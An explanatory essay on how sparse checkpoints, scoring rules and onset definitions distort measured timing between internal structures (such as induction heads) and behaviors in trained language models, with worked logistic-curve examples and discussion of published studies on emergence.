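# Measuring whether behavioral and structural changes coincide across sparse training checkpoints

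## What is being compared, and why sparse checkpoints make it hard

A neural network gains abilities through a long series of small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model, for example, produces noise at first, then learns to repeat a phrase correctly, and later to make verbs agree with their subjects. Groups of weights also take on recognizable jobs during training, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, can often find these groups and score them. When an ability and an internal structure seem to arrive together, a natural guess is that the structure produces the ability. If the structure arrives first, watching for it might give advance notice of the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists such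 early warning among the possible safety uses of this research, but notes that nearly all the evidence for it is retrospective, meaning that researchers find the structure in the finished network and then look for it in older saved copies.

Every such claim compares two dates, and the saved copies that supply the dates are usually few.

### Checkpoints, markers and lags

Developers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the training program takes a batch of tokens, computes the loss (a number that is high when the network gave little probability to the token that came next) and adjusts the network's weights to lower it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, dated by the number of steps or tokens so far. The number of tokens per step varies between models. Pythia, a family of public language models with 154 checkpoints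 for each size, reaches step 1,000 after about 2.1 billion tokens, while a model with batches half as large reaches it after about 1 billion.

Checkpoints can be evenly spaced, say one every 50 steps, or logarithmically spaced, with each one at a fixed multiple of the step before it. Logarithmic spacing saves much storage and puts many checkpoints early, when most things change fast, but the gaps grow as training goes on. Pythia combines the two, with checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512 and then at every thousandth step.

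To compare an ability with a structure, a researcher reduces each to a marker, a number computed at every checkpoint. A behavioral marker comes from the network's outputs, such as its accuracy on a task. A structural marker comes from the weights or from the internal activations, the intermediate values computed on the way to an output. Many structural markers are scores for attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones in a transformer, the standard design for language models. The researcher then assigns each marker an onset using a stated rule, such as the first crossing of a threshold. The lag is the behavioral onset minus the structural onset. If the structure appears after 3 billion training tokens and the behavior after 4 billion, the lag is +1 billion, meaning the structure came first. A negative lag means the behavior did.

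When a marker is below its threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, the onset falls somewhere between them, and those two checkpoints form its bracket. Statisticians call such partial knowledge censoring. At either end of the record, the bracket has only one side. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) searched for the attention heads that continue repeated patterns in three models with about a billion active parameters each, using about ten checkpoints per model. The earliest public checkpoint comes after 2 million tokens for Pythia 1B, 2 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu dates the pattern-continuing circuit in OLMo to 23 billion tokens, where the previous checkpoint in the sample was at 10 billion. Xu dates the OLMoE circuit to 20 billion tokens, but it could have formed at any time before then because no earlier checkpoint exists.

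Many markers stay low, climb, and level off. The usual idealization of such a climb is the S-shaped logistic curve:

m(t) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−(t − c)/w))

Here t is training time, a is the level before the change, and b is the level after it. The midpoint c is the time at which the marker is halfway from a to b, and the width w sets how gradual the rise is. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, widths. Training time can be measured in tokens or the logarithm of tokens, and a rise that is symmetric on one scale is asymmetric on the other. The curve has no first moment of change, because it lies above a at every t. Even for this simple curve, the onset has to be defined by a rule, and the simplest rule is to take the midpoint.

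### The induction-head case

The claim that set the pattern for later work comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The paper studied in-context learning in a broad sense, meaning that a language model predicts the later tokens of a text better than the early ones because it has more text to go on.

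The behavioral marker, the in-context learning score, is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A network that uses the extra 450 tokens has a lower loss at the later position, so the score is negative, though the paper reports its size as a positive number. The score is in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the network assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4, as a geometric average).

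The structural marker tracks induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". To score a head, Olsson and colleagues fed the network a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict them. The prefix-matching score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average share of attention that the head gives, from each repeated token, to the token that came just after an earlier occurrence. It measures only the looking back, and a separate score measures the copying.

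In models with more than one layer, in-context learning grew abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens according to the paper (about 1 to 3 billion for the small models). It rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes. They cannot form ordinary induction heads, which need one head to pass information to another in a later layer.

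The small models were saved often enough to date these events quite finely, but the full-scale models had far fewer snapshots. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model, one every 50 steps or about 50 million tokens, so around 40 of them fall within the change. The six full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had 15 snapshots each, or 14 for the largest. These were taken at doubling intervals from step 2^5 to step 2^17, with one or two final saves. In the four smaller of these six, the relevant snapshots are at about 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only the second lies between 2.5 and 5 billion.

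Suppose both markers in such a model follow logistic curves, with midpoints at 3.25 billion tokens for the induction heads and 3.75 billion for in-context learning. The true lag is +0.5 billion tokens. Both markers are below half height at the 2.15 billion checkpoint and above it at the 4.3 billion checkpoint, so both onsets are recorded at 4.3 billion. Swapping the midpoints changes the lag to −0.5 billion but leaves the recorded onsets the same. Two onsets recorded at the same checkpoint are an apparent coincidence, whatever the true lag.

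Olsson and colleagues selected the window from the behavioral curve alone, using the derivative of the in-context learning score, and then observed that the heads' curves rise inside it. This is a reasonable way to show that the two changes are close, but a weak way to show that they are simultaneous, because a rise anywhere in a window 2.5 billion tokens wide counts as a match. If the behavioral onset is in the middle of the window, the structural onset could come up to 1.25 billion tokens before or after it and still count.

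The paper warns that in the large models co-occurrence over only 15 points in time is "less surprising and weaker evidence". It also raises the possibility of a shared cause. During the window, the network may acquire a general ability to combine the work of heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads and other sources of in-context learning to appear together. Finer checkpoints would not rule this out. The researchers looked for a scheduled change in the training settings that could explain the timing and found none that fit, although in the small models the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps the start of the change. They also supported their argument with evidence beyond timing by removing heads from the small models to see what was lost and by altering the architecture so that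 induction heads could form more easily.

The case has since become the standard example, and Barez and colleagues still use it to illustrate how to study a network across training. But they also report later work in controlled settings in which many heads gradually develop induction-like behavior and their contributions add up, so the total can change abruptly even if no single head does. They describe induction heads that turn into function vector heads, which come to dominate in-context learning from a few worked examples. A structural marker that follows the single best induction head could therefore give a different onset from one that sums over all heads, even though a reader would assume both measure the same structure.

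### Two recent claims

Researchers continue to report coincidences and orderings of this kind. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognizable patterns in the text. They used a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns one dictionary of features for many checkpoints at once. The crosscoder has a separate decoder vector for each feature at each checkpoint. Their structural marker was the length of that vector, which measures how strongly the feature is present. Their behavioral marker was how far the network's predictions departed from the true frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighboring tokens.

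In Pythia models of 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, most of the features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000, about when the departure from the token frequencies had become small. Ge and colleagues propose that the network first learns coarse statistics and that features form once that learning nears completion, which is a negative lag in the terms used here. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They list their reliance on discrete snapshots as a limitation, because a crosscoder needs more compute for each snapshot added. Even the full public set has few checkpoints around the turning point, and the nearest ones to step 1,000 are steps 512 and 2,000.

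These results also show how much the date assigned to a change depends on the marker used to detect it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features for induction mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, a range that starts at about 20 billion tokens. Induction heads in smaller Pythia models form within the first 4 billion tokens. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size, but any date given for induction should be accompanied by what was measured.

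The second claim comes from a much smaller system, a transformer trained to predict line breaks in synthetic text of fixed line width, which requires counting the characters in the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) finds that the network's internal representations of the count become ordered along a one-dimensional curve, or manifold, and that this curve emerges "coinciding with the onset of accurate line-break prediction". Removing the part of the activation space that holds the count had no effect early in training and did increasing damage as the manifold took shape. This experiment connects the structure to the behavior, which matching dates alone cannot do, but it doesn't show which began first, because the damage could grow with the manifold even if either one started slightly before the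 other.

### Three verdicts

The result of a lag measurement is "structure first" if every lag compatible with the record is positive, and "behavior first" if every compatible lag is negative. If the compatible lags include zero, the order is unresolved.

Barez and colleagues collect several published cases in which structure changes before behavior. The best known is grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but begins to generalize to new ones only much later. Measures of the general solution inside the network rise steadily while accuracy on new examples is still flat. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) reports a case in which behavior changes first. It follows two Pythia models over 22 checkpoints each and computes, from the weights of every attention head, how directional the head's matching of tokens is. In-context learning appeared between 1 and 4 billion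 tokens. The median of the weight measure fell mostly afterwards, over the hundredfold stretch of training up to 300 billion tokens, from 0.61 to about 0.4 in one model and 0.45 in the other. The behavioral change came first on any plausible reading of the checkpoints.

Li also gives an example where the order is unresolved, involving the head that attends most strongly to the immediately preceding token, which induction heads rely on. Li asked whether a signature in this head's weights appears before the head starts attending that way. Li calls the attention pattern behavior, but it is internal to the network, so both markers are structural in the sense used here. The dating problem is the same. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the attention score rose from 0.37 to 0.95, and the head's rank on the weight signature jumped from the bottom few percent of heads to the top tenth. Li concludes that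 at this resolution "neither leads", and that observation cannot settle the order within the formation window. Yet the paper's formal answer to its prespecified question is that the signature is "simultaneous" with formation.

"Not resolved" is a weaker finding than "simultaneous". It means the saved checkpoints allow a lead in either direction, and more checkpoints might reveal one. To support the claim that the changes in the network were simultaneous, a researcher has to show that the lag is smaller than some stated amount. With halfway thresholds, Li's two onsets fall between the same two checkpoints, which are 488 steps apart, so the lag could be anything up to 488 steps, or about a billion tokens, in either direction. With a threshold of 0.3 for both markers, the attention pattern comes first, because the attention score had already passed 0.3 at step 512, when the weight signature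 was still near the bottom of the ranking.

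## Scoring the two markers: how all-or-nothing rules move an onset

To date a change, researchers must first score the network's outputs at each checkpoint. They often take the scoring rule from an existing benchmark, and many benchmarks give no credit for partly correct answers. The change appears later under such a rule than under one that credits each part, even when both score the same outputs. The examples below define a marker's onset as the midpoint of its rise, and the next section covers other definitions.

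### Exact match

Exact match gives an answer 1 if every token in it is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network is learning a task whose answers are k tokens long, and its chance of getting any one token right at step t follows a logistic curve from 0 to 1:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t0)/w))

If the tokens are right or wrong independently of each other, the chance that all k are right is p(t)^k. This reaches one half when p(t) = 2^(−1/k), which means that 1 + e^(−(t − t0)/w) = 2^(1/k). Solving for t gives

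t = t0 − w · ln(2^(1/k) − 1)

For k = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the onset stays at t0. For longer answers the logarithm is negative, so the onset comes after t0. With t0 = 1,000 and w = 100 steps, the network gets half of all five-token answers right only once it gets 87% of single tokens right, at about step 1,191. Ten-token answers require 93%, which the network reaches at about step 1,263.

Each doubling of the answer's length adds about 0.7 widths to the delay. The delay is proportional to the width, so it is longest for gradual changes. With a width of w = 1,000 steps, the delay for a five-token answer is about 1,906 steps, nearly two of Pythia's regular checkpoint intervals.

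Exact match shifts the accuracy curve much more than it steepens it. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% in about 439 steps for single tokens and 331 for five-token answers. The change looks sudden mainly because exact match hides the early part. At step 1,000, the network gets half of the tokens right but only 3% of the five-token answers and 0.1% of the ten-token ones. On a test of 200 questions with ten-token answers, it would most likely score zero.

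The structural marker is also logistic, with the same width and its midpoint at step 1,000. The table gives the lag that a researcher would record in two cases. In the first, per-token accuracy and the structure move together. In the second, per-token accuracy has its midpoint at step 809, 191 steps before the structure's.

| Tokens in the answer | Delay from exact match | Recorded lag, true lag 0 | Recorded lag, true lag −191 |
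|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −191 |
| 2 | 88 | +88 | −103 |
| 5 | 191 | +191 | 0 |
| 10 | 263 | +263 | +72 |
| 20 | 334 | +334 | +143 |

In the third column, the two changes are simultaneous, but the structural change appears to come up to 334 steps before the behavioral one. In the last column, behavior changes first, but a five-token task makes the two changes appear to coincide, and a ten-token task reverses their order. Denser checkpoints wouldn't help with either error, because the scoring rule shifts the curve that the checkpoints sample.

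Real token errors are not independent, because some questions are easier than others and one wrong token often leads to another. When errors cluster in the same answers, the delay shrinks, and it disappears if the tokens of an answer are always right or wrong together. A researcher can check how far the formula applies by comparing measured exact match with p^k at each checkpoint.

Continuous rules can move the onset too. Suppose the network starts by guessing evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the correct token has a probability of 1 in 50,000, and that probability then climbs to 1 on the logistic curve above. The log-probability is halfway up when the probability is about 1 in 224, some 541 steps before the probability is halfway up. Log-probability is a good marker for the first signs of learning, but a lag computed from it measures something different from a lag computed from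 accuracy.

### Ranks, cut-offs and counts

The network scores 1 on a multiple-choice question if it gives the correct option more probability than any other option. Accuracy therefore depends only on the sign of the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option.

Suppose the margin on a question rises from −3 to +1 nats, again with midpoint 1,000 and width 100. It crosses zero three quarters of the way up, at about step 1,110. If it rises from −1 to +3 instead, it crosses zero a quarter of the way up, at about step 890. Unlike exact match, a rank rule can make a change look early as well as late, depending on the starting margin. Averaging over many questions with different starting margins smooths these crossings into one curve, whose midpoint depends on the mix of questions.

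The log-probability of the correct option alone is a poor substitute, because a network that learns what answers look like will raise the probability of right and wrong options together. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, cite earlier work in which this happened for most of training and the probabilities diverged only at the end. A marker based on the correct option alone would have dated the ability to a time before the network could tell the options apart.

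Structural markers have the same problems, though the debate about scoring has mostly concerned behavior. Researchers often count an attention head as an induction head once its prefix-matching score passes a cut-off. If the score rises from 0 to 0.9 with a midpoint at step 1,000 and a width of 100 steps, the head qualifies at about step 931 with a cut-off of 0.3 and at about step 1,208 with a cut-off of 0.8. A head that levels off at 0.4 never qualifies with a cut-off of 0.5, however much it contributes to the network's predictions.

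The measured onset also depends on how the heads' scores are combined. Suppose ten heads have scores that rise from 0 to 1, with midpoints at steps 600, 700 and so on up to 1,500. The best head's score is halfway up at step 600, and the average score at step 1,050. A rule requiring all ten heads to score above 0.5 puts the onset at step 1,500. Behavior that depends on the heads' combined output would probably follow the average, so a researcher who tracks the best head would report that the structural change came several hundred steps before the behavioral one. This may be true of induction heads, whose contributions add up.

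Some structural markers are products, so the exact-match formula applies to them unchanged. The theoretical part of *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) defines a circuit's completeness as the normalized product of the attention its heads give to each required position. If four such parts rise together with a width of 100 steps, their product reaches one half about 166 steps after each part does. This delays the structural marker, which would make behavior appear to lead. Percentile ranks, like the one Li used for the weight signature of the previous-token head, behave like multiple-choice accuracy, because a head can rise in the ranking when other heads' scores fall.

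### The metric-artifact debate

The idea that a scoring rule can make a change look sudden became prominent in an argument about model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected 137 examples. On many of these tasks, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply.

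Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric could explain this. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of model size, so the probability of getting a token right rises smoothly. Exact match in effect raises that probability to the power of the answer's length, which gives a curve that stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The algebra is the same as above, with model size in place of training time.

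They had three kinds of evidence. In the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the hand-annotated cases of emergence. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvement, and a larger test set showed that even the small models had above-zero accuracy. They also created new "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing harsh metrics. In one case, average reconstruction error fell smoothly with model size, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off jumped. That share has the same form as a count of heads above a cut-off, so this is the closest published analogue to the structural problem.

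Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some earlier claims of emergence "appear to be mirages" but that other abilities might still appear abruptly. They also named two aggravating factors besides the metric: test sets too small to register low accuracy, and too few large models. Someone studying a training run faces the same problems, with too few checkpoints instead of too few large models.

Some of the replies are stronger than others. Wei and colleagues had already checked three text-generation tasks under every metric BIG-Bench provides, including several that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But a metric can give partial credit and still be nonlinear. One of the metrics, BLEU, multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that it changes sharply as token errors become rarer.

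A better objection is that smooth metrics may measure something other than the ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the same kind of score on a word-unscrambling task improved steadily with scale at first, then flattened, and that it correlated poorly with exact match. A marker based on such a score could date the ability to when the model learned to produce output of the right length and shape.

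Du and colleagues tested this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, which they trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They scored a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, had its turning point at the same loss.

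A second continuous measure, the Brier score, seemed to give a different result because it started improving before the loss reached 2.2. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Du and colleagues explain that the score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that always spreads it evenly scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

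Du and colleagues' reply is the most useful for dating a change during training. They plot performance against loss for successive checkpoints of one model, so a threshold in loss corresponds to a moment in each run. However, performance climbs gradually after that threshold, and their first checkpoint comes long after the period in which induction heads usually form. A continuous score for the final answer can also still depend on a product of probabilities. If a question requires all of five facts, the probability of the correct answer will stay near chance until the network has most of them, a delay that comes from the task itself.

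Most of the later evidence in the survey concerns model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how performance varies across random seeds at a fixed size. Near the size at which an ability usually appears, runs tend to fall into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails, and the share that succeeds grows smoothly with size. Chance can therefore determine whether a curve drawn from one run per size shows a jump. Berti and colleagues report that the two groups remain visible in a continuous per-token loss, which suggests that the split is not purely an artifact of the metric. To make many runs practical, Zhao and colleagues reinitialized the upper layers of pretrained language models and trained them further, rather than training each model from scratch.

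The survey also describes experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much the models memorized. The transitions appear in validation loss, a continuous measure computed on text held out from training. They occur as model size or the share of biographies increases, neither of which is training time. A study of several thousand public models, however, found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks.

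For training time itself, the survey cites grokking on real multi-step questions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. It found that some abilities appear sharply when the network learns the attention patterns the task relies on, and that the timing varies with the seed.

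Scoring rules can create apparent jumps, but some jumps are real. How much a rule distorts a measured lag depends on the width of the underlying change. Exact match on five tokens delays the onset by 1.9 widths, so if an ability appears within a few dozen steps, the delay is small. The delay is large when the change is slow, and a thresholded curve is a poor guide to whether the change was slow.

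### One mechanism, several behavioral dates

In one case from Dong's paper, the lag depends on which behavior is measured. The structural marker was the prefix-matching score of the best induction head, and its onset was the point where the score first crossed 0.5, interpolated between public Pythia checkpoints. Dong then divided the onset of several kinds of behavior by the structural onset, so a ratio above 1 corresponds to a positive lag.

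In-context learning on real text began at 0.93 to 0.97 times the structural onset, which Dong describes as simultaneous with the mechanism. Strict copying began later, at 1.27 times the structural onset. The ability to infer labels from a few worked examples emerged at about five times the structural onset, and never emerged in the 70-million-parameter model.

If the mechanism formed at step 1,000, real-text in-context learning would date to steps 930 to 970 and strict copying to step 1,270. The first gap in particular is far too small for Pythia's checkpoints to resolve. Dong also concludes that the mechanism came first in 15 of 15 pairs of model and task. Ratios below 1 seem inconsistent with that, since taken at face value they put the behavior slightly before the mechanism.

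The paper doesn't state how it scored the two early behaviors, so the factor of 1.27 has at least two explanations. Strict copying may need something that the network learns after the induction head. Or copying may have improved along with the head, and the strict scoring rule made its onset appear later. The second explanation seems plausible. If per-token copying accuracy is logistic in the logarithm of training time and a copy counts only when five tokens match, the rule delays the onset by a factor of 1.27 when accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over a 1.7-fold increase in training time. Changes in Pythia happen at about that pace. For example, the previous-token head in Li's study formed while training time doubled.

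The same calculation suggests that a delay from exact-match scoring is unlikely to explain the few-shot result. For a five-token rule to produce a factor of five, per-token accuracy would have to rise over a fortyfold stretch of training. A rank rule could still contribute, because Dong notes that the models scored below chance on all the choice-based tests before the ability appeared, so their margins started out negative and had further to rise.

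Dong's best-tested lag is between two structural markers. The head that attends to the previous token forms before the induction head, and in five Pythia models the ratio of the later onset to the earlier one was about 1.24. Using this fixed ratio, Dong predicted the induction onset in six further models with a median error of 5%, and OLMo 1B, a model from another family, had a ratio of 1.244. Both markers are attention scores of a single best head with the same threshold, so the test for one was not much stricter than the test for the other. The stable ratio makes the order credible and allows prediction, but the value of 1.24 is specific to these scores, and averaging over heads could give a different one.

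### Do synchronized jumps rule out an artifact?

One response to Schaeffer and colleagues is to collect several continuous measures and see whether they jump together. Hong and Hong (2025) take this approach in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare's text, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 tokens, split the output into words, and labeled a word correct if it occurs in the training text.

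From these labels they computed the average length of the correct words and the number of distinct correct and incorrect words. They also counted the words of each kind in successive 21-word windows and measured how far the counts departed from a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected of rare, independent events. Most of these measures changed markedly around step 250, while the training and validation losses stayed smooth. Hong and Hong take the agreement of "multiple independent, continuous metrics" as evidence that the network really reorganized.

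The metrics are not independent. They all come from the same 30,000 tokens, so an unusual sample at one checkpoint would affect all of them. More importantly, they all depend on an exact-match label, under which one wrong letter usually makes a word incorrect. Even a continuous statistic will show improvement late if it is computed from all-or-nothing labels. The growth in average word length could also come from the label. Long words need more letters in a row to be right, so as accuracy per letter improves smoothly, they start being labeled correct later than short words.

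Every window has 21 words, so the correct and incorrect counts always add up to 21 and have the same variance. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, that variance is 21q(1 − q). The index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean and equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones.

As q rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.1 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Correct words become more regular than Poisson, while incorrect words approach it. Hong and Hong report this exchange as the defining sign of the transition, but a rise in q alone would produce it at any speed. This simple model doesn't explain a brief reversal they saw in the index for correct words, so something more may have happened during the reversal. Still, the agreement among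 the measures adds little to what the share of correct words already shows.

Of the evidence here, only the smooth loss curves don't depend on the labels. They are consistent with a gradual improvement that only looks abrupt because of the labels, but a loss averaged over all characters could also hide a sudden change in a small part of the task. Measures with separate inputs and no shared label would distinguish these possibilities. For example, Hong and Hong could track both the probability that the network gives to the next letter inside words of held-out text and an attention score computed on random characters. The induction-head study came closer to this, because it measured in-context learning on ordinary text and prefix matching on random tokens.

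### Scoring each marker twice

A researcher can find out how much of a lag comes from scoring by applying both a continuous rule and a thresholded rule to each marker. Pairing each behavioral rule with each structural rule gives four lags. The behavioral rules might be per-token accuracy and exact match for generated answers, or the margin and accuracy for multiple choice. For attention heads, the structural rules might be the average score and the number of heads above a cut-off.

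In the earlier case, per-token accuracy reaches its midpoint at step 809 and the score of a single head does so at step 1,000. Scoring behavior by exact match on five tokens moves the behavioral onset to step 1,000. Counting the head only when its score exceeds 0.8 moves the structural onset to about step 1,139.

| | Head score, continuous | Head score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy | −191 | −330 |
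| Exact match, five tokens | 0 | −139 |

No combination puts the structure first, and the one apparent coincidence comes from pairing a strict rule for behavior with a lenient one for structure. Someone reporting only that cell would conclude that the changes were simultaneous. Using thresholds for both markers doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the thresholds delay the two measured onsets by different amounts. Here the delays differ by about 52 steps, so the bottom right cell would have read +52 if the changes had been simultaneous.

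If all four lags have the same sign, the order doesn't depend on these scoring choices. Otherwise, the researcher should say that it does and give all four lags. Readers also need the length of the answers, the score expected from guessing, the number of test questions and any cut-off for heads, since each can change an onset date. Rescoring requires no new training if the researcher keeps the network's output for every question and the score of every head at every checkpoint. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore Google's LaMDA models only because BIG-Bench had published their outputs, and they had no access to several other models with claimed emergent abilities.

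## Defining the onset: thresholds, slopes and sustained change

After scoring the markers, a researcher must turn each curve into a date. Some papers date a change at the first sign of improvement, some at the halfway point, and some when the curve has nearly leveled off, and most of them call the result an onset. When a change is slow, these dates are far apart, so the choice of rule can determine which of two changes appears to come first.

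### Two curves with one midpoint

Suppose an attention head's score and a network's accuracy on a task both rise from 0 to 1 on logistic curves with their midpoints at step 1,000. The head's score has a width of 50 steps and the accuracy a width of 200, so the accuracy climbs four times as slowly. A curve with midpoint c and width w reaches the level θ at

t(θ) = c + w · ln(θ / (1 − θ))

The logarithm is −2.2 at 10%, zero at 50% and +2.2 at 90%. The table applies several rules to both curves, and the lags were computed before rounding.

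| Rule | Head score (structure) | Accuracy (behavior) | Recorded lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10% | 890 | 561 | −330 |
| Greatest acceleration | 934 | 737 | −198 |
| Reaches 50%, or steepest slope | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reaches 90% | 1,110 | 1,439 | +330 |
| Reaches 99% | 1,230 | 1,919 | +689 |

The same two curves can support "behavior first", "simultaneous" or "structure first", depending on the definition of onset. Each row is valid because accuracy starts rising before the head's score and finishes after it, and a single number can't represent both differences.

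When both markers have the same threshold θ, the lag is the difference between the midpoints plus the difference between the widths times ln(θ / (1 − θ)). The lag has the same sign at every threshold from 10% to 90% only if the midpoints differ by more than 2.2 times the difference in widths, or 330 steps here. If the widths are equal, the lag is the same at every threshold.

Using different thresholds for the two markers can produce a lag where none exists. If the structural and behavioral markers follow identical curves with a width of 200 steps, dating the structure at 10% and the behavior at 90% gives a lag of +879 steps.

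High thresholds are common in work on grokking. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) sets the onset at the first step with 99% test accuracy. Over nine runs, this step averaged 3,398, with a standard deviation of 361. The threshold is adequate for separating runs that grok from runs that generalize early, but it dates the completion of the change. On a logistic curve, 99% comes 4.6 widths after the midpoint, so a structural marker dated at half height would appear to change first even if it moved together with accuracy.

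### Matching the rules and sweeping the threshold

Using different onset criteria for two changes is less of a problem when the difference biases the result against the reported order. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) compares when image-style generative models learn the rules of number grids, such as Latin squares and Sudoku, with when they begin to memorize their training examples. It dates rule learning at 85% accuracy, a threshold lowered because some tasks never reached 90%, and memorization at 10% above a baseline. Rule learning is therefore dated near its completion and memorization near its start. Memorization still came substantially later under one of the two ways of encoding the grids, so the order seems reliable and the gap is probably larger than the dates suggest. Under the other encoding, memorization mostly never reached its threshold, so in most cases there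 was no onset to compare.

A threshold sweep shows whether the order of two onsets depends on the thresholds chosen. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) runs one on simulated learners, crossing five thresholds for one marker (0.01 to 0.30) with five for the other (0.001 to 0.05). An onset requires three consecutive steps above the threshold. In each of two kinds of learner, the order was the same in every seed under all 25 combinations. The two kinds had opposite orders, so the onset rules alone didn't determine the order.

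Real learning curves don't always pass this test. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small language models for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that each contain one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, so guessing scores 50%. They then split the pairs by whether the phrase carrying the grammatical contrast had appeared word for word in the training text. Their lag, which compares two behavioral markers, is the first checkpoint with 80% accuracy on the unexposed pairs minus the first with 80% on the exposed pairs.

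For the five grammatical phenomena they analyzed, the lags ranged from 100 to 900 steps over three runs of a 60-million-parameter model. For one run, they also report when accuracy on the unexposed pairs reached other thresholds:

| Phenomenon | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 500 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 700 | 1,300 |
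| Subject–verb agreement, set 2 | 700 | 700 | 800 | 1,200 | never |
| Irregular past participles | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,400 | never |
| "There is" constructions | 800 | 1,100 | 1,400 | never | never |

Determiner–noun agreement reaches the 70% threshold 100 steps before the first subject–verb set but reaches the 80% threshold 400 steps after it. These figures compare onsets rather than lags, and without the matching onsets for the exposed pairs, the table can't show whether the lag would hold at a different threshold.

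The measured onset also depends on the height at which each curve levels off. In the second subject–verb set, accuracy on the unexposed pairs peaked at 80.8%, averaged over the runs. The 80% threshold is therefore 97% of the way from guessing to the peak, so it marks the end of the rise. If the exposed pairs level off higher, they reach 80% earlier in their rise, which would produce a positive lag even if the two curves climbed together. Muckatira and colleagues compared each lag with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes, and most lags were too large to be chance. However, this test can't distinguish a later rise from a lower plateau, because two random groups of pairs level off at about the same height.

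The rule also affected which phenomena the study included. Muckatira and colleagues dropped four sets of sentence pairs because accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. A sixth eligible set had a lag of zero in all three runs, and they left it out of the main analysis.

### Absolute levels and fractions of the maximum

A relative threshold removes differences in height between markers. It should be a fraction of each marker's rise from a stated floor to its maximum, because a fraction of the maximum alone can fall below the floor. On a two-option test where accuracy peaks at 80%, half of the maximum is 40%, which is below guessing, so that threshold would date the onset to the first checkpoint. Halfway between guessing (50%) and the peak is 65%.

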